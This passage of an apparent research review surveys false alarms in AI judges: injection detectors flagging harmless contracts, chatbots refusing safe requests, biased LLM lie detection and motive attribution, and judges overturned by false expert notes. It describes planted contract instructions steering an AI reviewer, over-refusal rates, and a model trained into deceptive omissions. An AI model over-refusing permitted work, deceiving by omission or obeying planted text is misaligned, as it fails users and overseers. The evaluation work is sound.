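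Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* by removing the trigger words from the 113 sentences that contained three of them. ProtectAI v2's flag rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, LakeraGuard's from 58.5% to 47.7%, and Deepset's only from 87.6% to 86.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that surface words drive the rejections. That fits the ProtectAI v2 result, but most of LakeraGuard's flags must have had another cause.

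LakeraGuard's 58.5% is also hard to reconcile with the earlier result. Even if every sentence it flagged in Li and Liu's test had been among these 113, the rate would have been 37%. The service or its settings had probably changed.

Newer safety classifiers do better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard flagged 3.5% of the three-word sentences and Granite 10.6%. But these are general safety filters, and their rates may be low partly because they aren't designed to detect injections. The test has also been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train classifiers not to flag similar sentences.

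Such training may not help much with other harmless text. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 872 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, on security, AI instructions and similar topics, from public sources, and wrote another 600. Their best detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless text, 31% of the public look-alikes and 48% of the ones they wrote. After they retrained it with 419 additional harmless look-alikes, it flagged only 0.1% of the ones they wrote, but still 31% of the public ones. Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem either, because one version of the detector scored about a third of all the look-alikes above 0.9 out of 1.

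Shire and Kim warn that these rates don't predict how often a detector would flag everyday messages, because they chose the prompts to be difficult. If 2% of a company's harmless messages resembled the public look-alikes and the rest were ordinary, the same detector would flag about 1.8% of all the harmless messages. A security team, whose messages are often about attacks, would see a much higher rate. Shire and Kim also calculate that if one text in a thousand is an attack, only about 7% of this detector's flags would be correct.

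### LLM judges and harmless instructions

Contracts are a natural test because even ordinary ones are full of commands, so nobody has to select difficult examples. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, ran eleven small detectors and two LLM judges on 683 commercial contracts and 510 public ones. They split each contract into passages and counted the contract as flagged if any passage was flagged, so long contracts had more chances to be flagged.

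Two of the small detectors, Deepset and DistilBERT, flagged every public contract. (In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), Deepset also flagged every harmless passage of software documentation.) The smallest version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the public contracts, but it was no better than chance at telling a contract with a planted attack from the same contract without one. The LLM judges did far better. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 1.7% of the commercial contracts and 5% of the public ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 flagged none. Opus reliably gave contracts higher scores when they contained an attack, so it did not avoid false alarms simply by scoring every contract low.

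Heimann and colleagues also inserted a harmless instruction that told any AI system reviewing the contract to include the effective date in every summary. One of the matching attacks used almost the same opening but told the AI system to record that the contract contained no service commitments. Opus did not flag the harmless instruction, while Haiku flagged it about 80% of the time.

When Haiku was given such instructions on their own, it flagged the harmful ones 94 percentage points more often than the harmless ones. It did much worse when they were inside a contract, and the paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps a sentence addressed to a machine looks out of place among clauses addressed to people. The judges were asked whether text had been "planted to manipulate an automated reader", and Haiku may have responded to "planted" more than to "manipulate".

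The share of harmless texts flagged also depends on the threshold. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, had GPT-5.5 estimate the probability that a text was an attack. At a threshold of 50%, it flagged 13% of harmless texts, nearly all of which came from Shire and Kim's benchmark, and missed 17% of attacks. On a separate sample used to set the threshold, they found that catching every attack required flagging any text rated above about 5%, which included 98.6% of the harmless texts.

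By contrast, the six LLM judges in *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), including GPT-6 Astra, detected 95% to 98% of injections without flagging any of the clean cases. Most of these models are newer than GPT-5.5, but the test texts were also different, so the change in models may not fully explain the improvement.

### Refusals of safe requests

Chatbots sometimes refuse a safe request because it sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest, an early test of this error, combines safe requests that sound dangerous with unsafe ones for contrast. Recent models rarely make the error on this test. The six tested in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's 250 safe requests.

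Harder tests still produce many refusals, though not always by the model itself. On OR-Bench-Hard, a separate filter blocked 17.4% of prompts before they reached Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 55 of 60 attempts at harmless biology prompts, but these were only 12 prompts, each tried five times. Mistral Large 3 refused almost nothing in the whole collection, which also included more sensitive prompts.

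Such differences partly reflect how much risk a developer will accept. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater hacking ability, and that its filters will block some harmless uses as a result. Anthropic is accepting false alarms to avoid misses, which doesn't require the filter to attribute bad intent to anyone.

Instructions can move the threshold in a similar way. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models different standing instructions and measured how often they refused safe and unsafe requests. The models refused more readily when instructed to prioritise refusing (average criterion c = 0.30) than when instructed to prioritise answering (c = 0.55). Their ability to distinguish safe from unsafe requests changed less, with d′ ranging from about 2.25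 to 2.46 across the types of instruction that differed most. The finding is less certain for the three most advanced models, which were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

A refusal is also weak evidence of what the model thinks of the person asking. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs the same questions with different purposes. Someone who asks how to light a fire without matches may be going camping or planning to burn evidence. A model could refuse because a few people would misuse the answer, even if it assumes this person probably wouldn't.

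Some refusals seem to have nothing to do with the user's motives. In one task in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose between a gamble and a sure option. It refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did, although the order reveals nothing about the user. When researchers ask about motives directly, models can be more charitable than people. Wu and Shi (2026) report in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* that models ascribe less malice to a whistleblower than human readers do.

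## Experiments on how readily models suspect lies and bad motives

Some judges flagged four out of five innocent film scenes, yet models attributed less malice to a story about a whistleblower than people did. If language models had a general tendency to suspect bad intent, it should also appear in simpler tasks, such as deciding whether a speaker is lying or explaining why somebody acted as they did. Lie detection is a useful test because researchers often know which statements are lies. The results show both too much suspicion and too little, sometimes in the same model.

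### Interrogations and talk about friends

In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 experiments in which they gave Google's gemini-1.5-flash video or audio recordings of people and had it judge whether the people were lying. The experiments differed in the length of the recordings, the share of liars, the background information and the persona assigned to the model, such as a federal investigator or a first-year student.

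*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a Michigan State University article on the research, reports that in short interrogations about cheating in a game, the model recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. Its false-alarm rate, the share of truths it called lies, was therefore 80.5%. These rates give a signal-detection d′ of about 0.2 and a c of about −0.97, so the model barely distinguished liars from honest people and was heavily biased towards answering "lie". A judge that called 83% of people liars at random would do almost as well.

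The same model was trusting rather than suspicious when people talked about their friends. It called 71.7% of those statements truthful and was right 57.7% of the time. If half of the statements were lies, it wrongly accused about 21% of the honest speakers and believed about 64% of the liars, which gives a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about 0.6. The model was poor at detecting lies in both settings.

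The model may have been suspicious in the interrogations because innocent and guilty people both deny cheating. The answers contained little to tell them apart, so the model may have relied on a guess about how many people questioned about cheating are guilty. An accusatory setting doesn't always make models suspicious. GPT-5 Chat flagged only 5% of the innocent courtroom exchanges described earlier, although it was looking for manipulation, not lies.

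The model did worse on longer interviews. Cohen's *Can AI detect when a person is lying* reports that its accuracy was only 42.7%, although people can judge these particular interviews with more than 70% accuracy. When Markowitz and Levine made lies as rare as they are in ordinary life, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9%. Because so few people were lying, nearly all the errors must have been honest people judged to be liars.

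Cohen reports that the personas changed how trusting the model was without making it more accurate, but Markowitz and Levine later wrote that the personas made no meaningful difference to its trust or its accuracy.

### Truth bias in people and models

People tend to believe what they are told. According to Levine's truth-default theory, this is a sensible habit because most statements are honest and constant doubt would make ordinary life difficult. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) cites meta-analyses in which untrained people detected lies no better than chance, though structured interviewing and analysis methods can raise accuracy to around 70%.

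Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, gave people and early chatbots the same task of judging whether statements were truthful. People called 59% to 64% of the statements truthful, depending on the prompt, and the models called 67% to 99% truthful. When not asked about honesty, GPT-4 did not raise the possibility of deception.

GPT-3.5 gave the most trusting results, catching only 1% of the lies when the question was neutral. After the researchers told it what share of the statements were lies, it caught 45% but wrongly accused 22% of the honest writers. The extra information hardly improved its ability to tell lies from honest statements (d′ rose from about 0.5 to 0.6), but made it call statements lies much more readily (c fell from about 2.6 to 0.5).

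Newer models judge honesty more like people do. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, read 700 statements from five collections, including denials of cheating, descriptions of friends, courtroom testimony and hotel reviews. The models called 59.7% of the statements truthful and were right 54.6% of the time, both close to typical human results.

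Markowitz and Levine then supplied each of seven theories of deception in turn. A program searched the main publications on the theory for relevant passages and gave them to the model along with the statement. Average accuracy stayed at 54.5%, but the share of statements that the models called truthful depended strongly on the theory. It was 88.1% with truth-default theory and 32.2% with the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details someone could check and liars avoid them. (Levine took no part in building or analysing the test of his own theory.)

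A natural disposition to suspect people should not be so easy to reverse. But the results also varied with the model and the type of statement, so there could still be strong leanings in particular settings despite the average of 59.7%. For example, models could still have a lie bias in interrogations like the one in the earlier experiments.

### Whether reasoning makes models more suspicious

Reasoning models are trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same companies on 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. Across three prompts, the reasoning models labeled an average of 59.33% of the reviews truthful, compared with 71.00% for the non-reasoning models.

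The table shows the results for the most neutral prompt, which asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. The error rates and signal-detection measures are calculated from the accuracy and truth bias reported by Barkett and colleagues.

| Judge | Reasoning model | Honest reviews called lies | Fake reviews believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 1% | 90% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
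| o3 | Yes | 25% | 41% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 8% | 67% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 14% | 47% | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 36% | 56% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 5% | 90% | 0.4 | 1.5 |

All six models leaned towards trust. Barkett and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model examine statements more critically, but o3 and GPT-4.1 told honest reviews from fake ones about equally well. The main difference was that o3 called a review fake on less evidence. The two DeepSeek models don't fit the explanation either, because the reasoning model was the more trusting one.

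The reasoning models that Barkett and colleagues tested had an average truth bias of 59.33%, which is at the bottom of the human range that Markowitz and Hancock found. The comparison is rough because the people judged a wider mix of statements, but it doesn't support Barkett and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models are still more truth-biased than people.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet became lie-biased when the prompt mentioned deception. It called 66.5% of the reviews truthful with the neutral prompt, but its average over all three prompts was 44.83%, so it must have called only about 34% truthful with the other two. GPT-4.1 still called 93% of the reviews truthful when a prompt warned that they might be deceptive.

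Barkett and colleagues link how trusting GPT-4.1, R1 and o4-mini are to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. But the prompts contained no opinion for the models to agree with. The models may instead have needed a lot of evidence before accusing a stranger.

Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step can also change how readily it calls a text deceptive. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, asked people to argue for a statement and to report what they believed. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement, whether or not the statement was true. Given a simple prompt, the first four models they tried called most of these arguments honest.

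The smaller models called more texts deceptive when the prompt told them to reason before answering. The effect was strongest in Mistral-7B, and honest German writers were falsely accused more often than English ones. The larger models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, mostly kept their bias toward judging texts truthful even when told to reason. They were hardly more accurate than the smaller models, and no model did much better than chance on these arguments.

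Velutharambath and colleagues don't establish why reasoning had this effect on the smaller models. Looking for reasons may make models more likely to accuse, because they can justify a guilty verdict more easily than an innocent one. Gao and colleagues noticed this with manipulation.

### Cues that mislead models

Some of the arguments were about camels. Two writers claimed that camels store water in their humps, but only one believed it. Mistral-7B called both honest. The text of such an argument may not show whether its writer is lying, just as the letting agent's message did not show whether the deadline was real.

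The models were told in the prompt that a writer's intention mattered more than factual accuracy. Even so, when Mistral-7B wrongly accused honest writers, it most often said they had misrepresented facts or science. A judge of this kind is therefore particularly likely to accuse people who are sincerely mistaken. In a collection of statements on freely chosen topics, many of the false accusations cited contradictions or gaps in logic, which honest people also produce.

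In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) looked for recurring cues in the reasons three models gave for their verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B cited vagueness in 16 verdicts on people talking about others they liked or disliked. It called all 16 speakers deceptive, but 11 were telling the truth. One speaker said they had stopped seeing somebody because of "that whole reason" without explaining it, as people often do in conversation.

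Vagueness was a better sign of lying in court testimony than in talk about friends, perhaps because testimony usually contains places, times and actions. Llama cited vagueness against 14 witnesses or defendants, and 11 of them were lying. The samples are small, but they suggest that the model applied the same rule in both settings even though it is more reliable in court.

The models also treated "um" and "uh" as signs of lying. This has some basis in psychology, because inventing a story takes effort, which can cause pauses. But honest people also pause when they are nervous or trying to remember. Llama's verdicts that mentioned these fillers were right 84% of the time for statements made in court and 61% of the time for talk about friends.

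Velutharambath and colleagues cite research showing that people speaking a second language give simpler and less detailed accounts even when they are truthful, so missing detail could count against them.

Miah and colleagues had the models choose a label first and justify it afterwards, so the stated reasons may not have caused the verdicts. The models still made the errors, but removing the hesitations from a transcript might not prevent them.

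Some apparent skill at lie detection may also come from how the test data were collected. In the hotel collection, paid writers wrote the fake reviews, while the honest ones came from travel sites. After Miah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on labelled examples, it classified 92% of the hotel reviews correctly, but the same procedure reached only 58% on talk about friends. On the hotel reviews, the model may have learned to recognise the paid writers' work. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that much past success in detecting deception came from similar quirks in the data. The d′ of about 1 for several models on hotel reviews is therefore probably higher than it would be for lies in general.

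### The whistleblower's motives

A judge can believe what a person says and still suspect their motives. Wu and Shi tested this with a story about a clinic where Dr Schmitt bills an insurer for services he never provided. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. In different versions, Bauer tells nobody, reports it to the clinic's compliance office, goes to the authorities or informs a national newspaper.

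The models rated 12 statements about Bauer's motives from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three statements were about duty, three about concern for others, three about self-interest and three about a wish to harm or humiliate. Wu and Shi compared the models' ratings with those of two human samples from an earlier study. The 125 people in one sample imagined learning of the events directly, and the 742 in the other imagined hearing about them later.

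Google's Gemma 4 12B rated the wish to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did, depending on what Bauer had done. When Bauer reported the fraud, it also rated self-interest about a point lower and concern for others about a point higher. Four Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) also rated the wish to harm lower than people did, by 0.08 to 1.71 points, when Bauer made a report.

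When Bauer stayed silent, Gemma gave him lower ratings than people did for every motive, including duty and concern for others, so it was not simply rating everyone kindly. Like people, Gemma rated his wish to harm highest when he went to the press.

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, had found much the same in five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all versions of the story, those models on average rated the wish to harm 1.07 points lower than people did and concern for others 1.13 points higher. People rated the wish to harm 0.66 points higher when Bauer reported the fraud than when he kept quiet, but the models' ratings did not consistently rise.

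That result makes it less likely that the models merely used the scale differently. If they had shifted every rating by a fixed amount, the difference between reporting and silence would have matched the difference in the human ratings. Most of the models also gave hostile motives less weight in judging Bauer's character, so suspected spite lowered their ratings of him less than it lowered people's. The five models agreed with people about which version of Bauer deserved the most praise, so a test of this overall judgment alone would have missed the disagreement about his motives.

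Rating scales also suggest motives that a reader might not have thought of, so Wu and Shi ran an open-ended test with another story. In it, an insurance employee named Stephan learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. In an earlier study, 201 people had explained the employee's actions in their own words. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version of the story.

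People named a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues in 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, depending on the version, while Gemma did so in 0% to 1%. When the researchers added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge against the colleagues, Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93%. When they instead added a sentence of similar length about moving an armchair, the share was only 0% to 7%, so most of the increase came from the grudge rather than the extra text.

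Wu and Shi kept only the first sentence of each completion, so people who wrote longer answers may have had more chances to mention several motives, including spite. Claude Sonnet 5.5 sorted all the human and machine answers without being told which were which. Its percentages for the human answers closely matched the original researchers' (a correlation of 0.91), although it recorded duty more often.

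No human participants saw the version with the grudge. A grudge is real evidence of a bad motive, so some of the rise from 55% to 93% is reasonable, but without a human figure for comparison, we can't tell whether it is too large. The model might be more charitable than people until it learns of a reason for malice, and more suspicious than people afterwards.

Gemma's completions gave charitable explanations for exposing wrongdoing but not for staying silent about it. When Stephan stayed silent, every completion named self-interest, compared with 81% of the human answers.

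### Testing for hidden suspicion

A suspicion could be present in a model's internal activity but missing from its answer, for instance because training discouraged accusations. Wu and Shi looked for this in Gemma with linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from that activity. They wrote four versions of each of 70 everyday events, one per motive, and trained a probe to recognise each motive from the activity these texts produced.

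Wu and Shi then used the probes to read Gemma's activity just before it rated Dr Bauer. They put the internal reading and the rating on a common scale, where 1 is the average for texts that state the motive outright and 0 is the average for texts that state its opposite. For the wish to harm, the internal reading was 0.10 and the rating was −0.02 when Bauer went to the compliance office. When he went to the authorities, the reading was 0.16 and the rating was 0.01. The model's low ratings therefore matched a weak internal signal.

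The probe could detect malice when the story stated it. A sentence saying that Bauer wanted to harm Schmitt raised the internal reading to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence that only gave Bauer a reason for resentment raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. But Wu and Shi's estimates of the gap between internal reading and rating lie at the edge of their 95% intervals (for example, −0.12 in an interval from −0.12 to 0.06), so slight suppression remains possible.

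When Bauer went to the compliance office, Gemma's ratings of Bauer's good motives were clearly higher than the probe readings from inside the model. For duty, the probe reading was 0.69 but the rating was 1.18, which was higher than the rating for texts that stated duty outright. For concern for others, the probe reading was 0.05 and the rating was 0.79.

Wu and Shi also changed Gemma's internal activity to test whether its ratings would change. They took the average difference in activity between texts about malice and texts about duty, and added 88% of it at the point where Gemma gives its rating. This raised the wish-to-harm rating to the human level, but the effect was not specific to malice. The self-interest rating also rose, almost to the human level, and the rating for concern for others, already too high, rose further.

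Adjusting a model's answers to match human ones could correct its inflated virtue ratings but would not add a suspicion the model had never formed. However, these internal results come from one fairly small open model, and a linear probe can miss information stored in another form. The Claude models gave similar ratings, but Wu and Shi could not examine their internal activity.

### Slights and accidents

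The whistleblower story is a poor test of general suspicion because Bauer exposes a fraud, so the obvious motive is a good one. A model could attribute good motives to whistleblowers and still judge a stranger's joke about a password to be suspicious. The story also has no correct answer, because Bauer is fictional. The human average only records lay opinion, and people who read spite into his report may themselves be over-attributing bad motives.

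Psychologists who study suspicion in people usually choose situations with no obvious good motive. Hostile attribution bias is a tendency to see hostile intent when someone's intentions are unclear. If a friend walks past without a greeting, most people might assume he didn't see them, but someone with a strong bias takes it as an insult. Researchers have found the bias in aggressive children, and people with paranoia also attribute harmful intent too readily.

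The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire measures hostile attribution bias by asking people to explain unpleasant events in which the other person's intent is unclear. Research on this bias has mostly used language models to score people's answers, as in *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (2025). This scoring doesn't show how the models themselves would explain the events.

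Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash about ambiguous behaviour, such as a supervisor turning cold, a teacher becoming distant and a friend not repaying a debt. Only nine of the 72 responses left the matter open. The others settled on an interpretation or gave advice that assumed one, often hedged with words such as "maybe".

A model can settle on an interpretation too early without assuming the worst. For example, Claude told a student who feared that a teacher thought poorly of them that they were "probably reading too much into it". When speakers described their own situation, the models built on the speaker's interpretation in 36% of responses, compared with 19% when the prompt described someone else's situation. A worried speaker might therefore receive a more hostile interpretation than a hopeful speaker would.

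Yuan and colleagues did not count hostile readings, and a single researcher coded the responses. They also set a strict standard, under which a response that admitted uncertainty could still be disqualified for giving advice. Even so, an LLM judge limited to yes or no must decide every ambiguous case, so a mild preference for the hostile reading would produce many accusations.

A cleaner test would use cases of accidental harm. The closest experiment is in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), where people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 judged whether a character had intended some harm. The harm was a means to the character's goal in some stories and a side effect in others. Claude and the people both rated the harm as more intentional when it was an avoidable means. The two models' ratings of intention correlated only weakly with each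 other (0.30).

A side effect that the character expects is not an accident, and two judges' ratings can correlate highly even if one judge sees more bad intent in every story. A direct test would give people and models the same mishap, such as a colleague spilling coffee on a laptop, in deliberate, accidental and unclear versions. If the accidental version includes the detail that the colleague tripped, any accusation of malice is an error, regardless of how people rate it on average.

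## Experiments that change the judge's instructions

How readily a model makes accusations depends partly on its prompt. In tests described earlier, some models' verdicts changed when a prompt named grooming, supplied a different theory of deception or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Later sections describe prompts that changed the verdicts of an 8B monitor and of a judge of collusion between AI agents. Many of these prompts differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference changed the verdicts.

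Take the letting agent's message again, which set a Friday deadline, asked for the deposit and ended, "I'd hate to see you lose it now." A judge could receive it with any of these invented instructions:

| What changes | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral) | Is this message manipulative? Answer yes or no. |
| The wording | Does this message manipulate its reader? Reply with yes or no. |
| The definition | Is this message manipulative? Count any message that hurries the reader into a decision. |
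| A request to look | Check this message for false urgency. Is it manipulative? |
| An assertion | A fraud specialist has confirmed that this message contains false urgency. Is it manipulative? |

Rewording the question should not change the verdict. A new definition can change the correct verdict if it counts any pressure to hurry, because the message hurries its reader whether or not the deadline is real. Asking the judge to look for false urgency does not change the correct verdict, but it may lead the judge to flag urgency of any kind. A judge that sees only the message has no evidence against the specialist's assertion that the urgency is false, and if the specialist really did check with the owner, "yes" may well be right.

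### Rewording the question

Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, so a test of wording has to measure that first. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 LLM judges 880 items in two wordings and also repeated the prompts unchanged. One pair of prompts asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" On prompts of this kind, Claude Haiku 4.5 always gave the same answer when the prompt was repeated unchanged and 95.6% of the time when it was reworded, so rewording lowered agreement by 4.4 percentage points.

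The average loss from rewording was 5.7 points when judges assessed factual accuracy, 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses, and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. It was 18.1 points when they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Much of this came from the scale, and the loss fell to 7.4 points when Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high and low. After allowing for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike, the researchers could establish a loss above 2 points, their threshold for practical importance, only for factual accuracy and coherence.

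These averages leave out judges that often disagreed with themselves, because inconsistency can hide the effect of wording. When Haiku ran inside an agent program instead of answering direct requests, its agreement with itself on factual questions fell from 100% to 91%. Rewording then seemed to lower agreement by only 1 point, although Haiku had become less reliable.

None of the tasks in *JudgeSense* involved manipulation, and its measure does not show whether verdicts moved toward "yes" or "no". A judge of manipulation that switched ten verdicts to "yes" and ten others to "no" would look unstable, even though it found manipulation no more often. Independent readers also did not confirm that each pair of prompts meant the same thing.

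*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a larger effect with two OpenAI judges that chose between pairs of good answers. Switching to a second prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. But the test used only ten questions, with answers deliberately close in quality, and the second prompt added step-by-step instructions as well as changing the wording. Even when the prompt stayed the same, an average of 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its own majority.

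### Changing the definition

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompts for judging deception. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played assistants that held sensitive information and had to answer a user's question. GPT-4o judged 200 of its answers with each prompt.

The older prompt, from *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), offered two labels, deceptive and truthful. The newer one added "ambiguous" and defined deception broadly, counting any answer meant to make the reader believe even one thing the context doesn't support. Leaving out important details can count. On the same answers, the measured deception rate was 23.5% with the older prompt and 30.0% with the newer one.

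Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the comparison on two more versions of the model, one from partway through a training process that often rewarded undetected lies and one from the end of it. A human annotator, who could not see which model or prompt was involved, labelled the answers for which the prompts led to different judgements.

| Version of the model | Deceptive, older prompt | Deceptive, newer prompt | Labels that differed | Human agreed with older | Human agreed with newer |
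|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.5% | 30.0% | 27 | 10 | 15 |
| Partly trained | 39.0% | 47.0% | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| Fully trained | 57.5% | 74.0% | 33 | 5 | 28 |

The judge agreed better with the annotator every time it used the prompt that flagged more answers, so a higher flag rate does not necessarily mean more errors. The evidence is strongest for the fully trained model, where the newer prompt added 33 flags and the annotator agreed with 28 of them. In one of this model's answers, a museum's AI system told the curator that preparations for a gala were going smoothly and did not mention that a prized Ming vase was probably a fake. With the older prompt, the judge had rated that kind of omission as truthful.

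The result for the original model is much less clear. The newer prompt flagged 18 answers that the older one had passed, but the annotator called only nine of all 27 disputed answers deceptive, so at least half of the extra flags were wrong or doubtful. The newer prompt's lead of five also depends on the seven answers that the annotator called ambiguous, a label the older prompt didn't offer. A broad definition may work well on a model that often deceives by omission but produce many false flags on one that rarely does.

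The broad definition could also lead the judge to misclassify answers from the fully trained model. When asked whether a delivery route was safe, the model warned of an "extremely high risk" of militant checkpoints but left out the exact figure of 35%. The newer prompt led GPT-4o to label this answer deceptive, but the annotator labeled it truthful because it disclosed the danger.

Only one person labelled the disputed answers, and that check could not reveal mistakes that both prompts made. In separate checks, Cundy and Gleave reported 91% agreement with human labels for the older prompt, and Hollinsworth and colleagues reported 86% for the newer one. Those figures come from different samples, so they don't show which prompt is better overall.

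### Suggesting the answer

A question can suggest an answer without asserting anything. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Framing QA* with questions about law, finance, medicine and robotics. In one case, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and the model must decide whether this is a question about courts. Without changing the facts of the case, a leading version asks whether it is a "consumer" question, and a stronger version first draws attention to the person's dissatisfaction with the closed store.

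Kim and colleagues found that a model could be accurate on average and still get every version right in almost no cases. This measure is very strict because each case with yes-or-no questions had at least 54 versions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get every version right in only about 6% of those cases.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested a blunter suggestion on four LLM judges. The judges decided whether AI agents had completed tasks such as moving records into a database, sorting files, researching a topic online or fixing a software bug. The judges could check the suggestion against the full record of each agent's work and use tools to inspect the result. Each dataset's own checks provided the right answers.

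Each judge assessed about 980 runs three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then assessed each run three more times with a note that contradicted its first verdict. The note claimed that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and was confident either that the agent had met all the requirements or that it had left some unmet.

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts overturned | Range across the five datasets | Accuracy if only the false notes are used |
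|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 36–48% | 47.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 6–48% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 12–77% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 3–27% | 66.8% |

Brown and colleagues report that the note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, which matches the average for Opus when each dataset is weighted equally. Opus was the most accurate judge without a note and the least accurate when the notes were false. The notes affected Sonnet least, perhaps partly because Sonnet 4.6 had also produced the agent runs in two of the datasets, including the largest.

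Some verdicts would have changed without any note. Since the note always opposed the judge's first verdict, a chance reversal looks the same as one the note caused, and Brown and colleagues do not subtract the judge's ordinary inconsistency from these rates as *JudgeSense* does. They also tried a weak note whose writer admitted to having "only skimmed" the run. It overturned 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the confident note. Chance reversals might account for much of the 8%, but they can't explain the difference between the two notes.

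Notes alleging failure did more damage than notes alleging success on four of the five datasets:

| Type of task | Correct "success" verdicts overturned by a note alleging failure | Correct "failure" verdicts overturned by a note alleging success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Online research | 53% | 14% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Work in a computer terminal | 28% | 5% |
| Software bugs | 21% | 36% |

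Brown and colleagues suggest that the software runs differed because they often included passing tests, which make an allegation of failure harder to believe. These runs made up about half of the total. When they are included, Sonnet's verdicts change about equally often after either kind of note, and Qwen's change slightly more often after notes alleging success.

### Requests compared with assertions

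In a separate experiment, Sonnet 4.6 read failed runs and marked which of seven or nine types of error each contained. Brown and colleagues measured what share of the unmarked types it added after reading a note. If it marked two of seven types without the note and four with it, it had added two of the five unmarked types, or 40%.

Notes asserting that the errors were present filled 46% to 65% of the remaining places, while notes asking the judge to verify them filled 22% to 24%. The verification requests were not entirely neutral, though, since one described the errors as "flagged" in an expert's first review and in need of checking. An instruction that only named the errors might have had less effect.

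The assertion's supposed source and stated certainty also mattered. The judge filled 80% of the remaining places when the note cited a domain expert, 62% when it gave no source, and 38% when it cited an earlier LLM judge. When the note cited an automated checker, the judge filled 62% if the note said the run was "definitely" showing the errors and 22% if it said "possibly". A note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

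This experiment had no answer key for the types of error, so an added mark is a change of verdict but not necessarily a mistake. The only judge was Sonnet, which had been the judge least affected by false notes in the main experiment.

### How a false note changes the verdict

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful reversals into three kinds. In the first, over-trust, the judge reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it. One agent had correctly moved 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed this and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but still marked the run as a failure, adding, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

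Some judges invented a reason to agree with the note. Brown and colleagues call this hallucination. In a file-sorting task, one judge found all nine files in the correct folders. It then supposed that the official check would look in a different directory, although the judge had already confirmed that it was looking in the right one itself.

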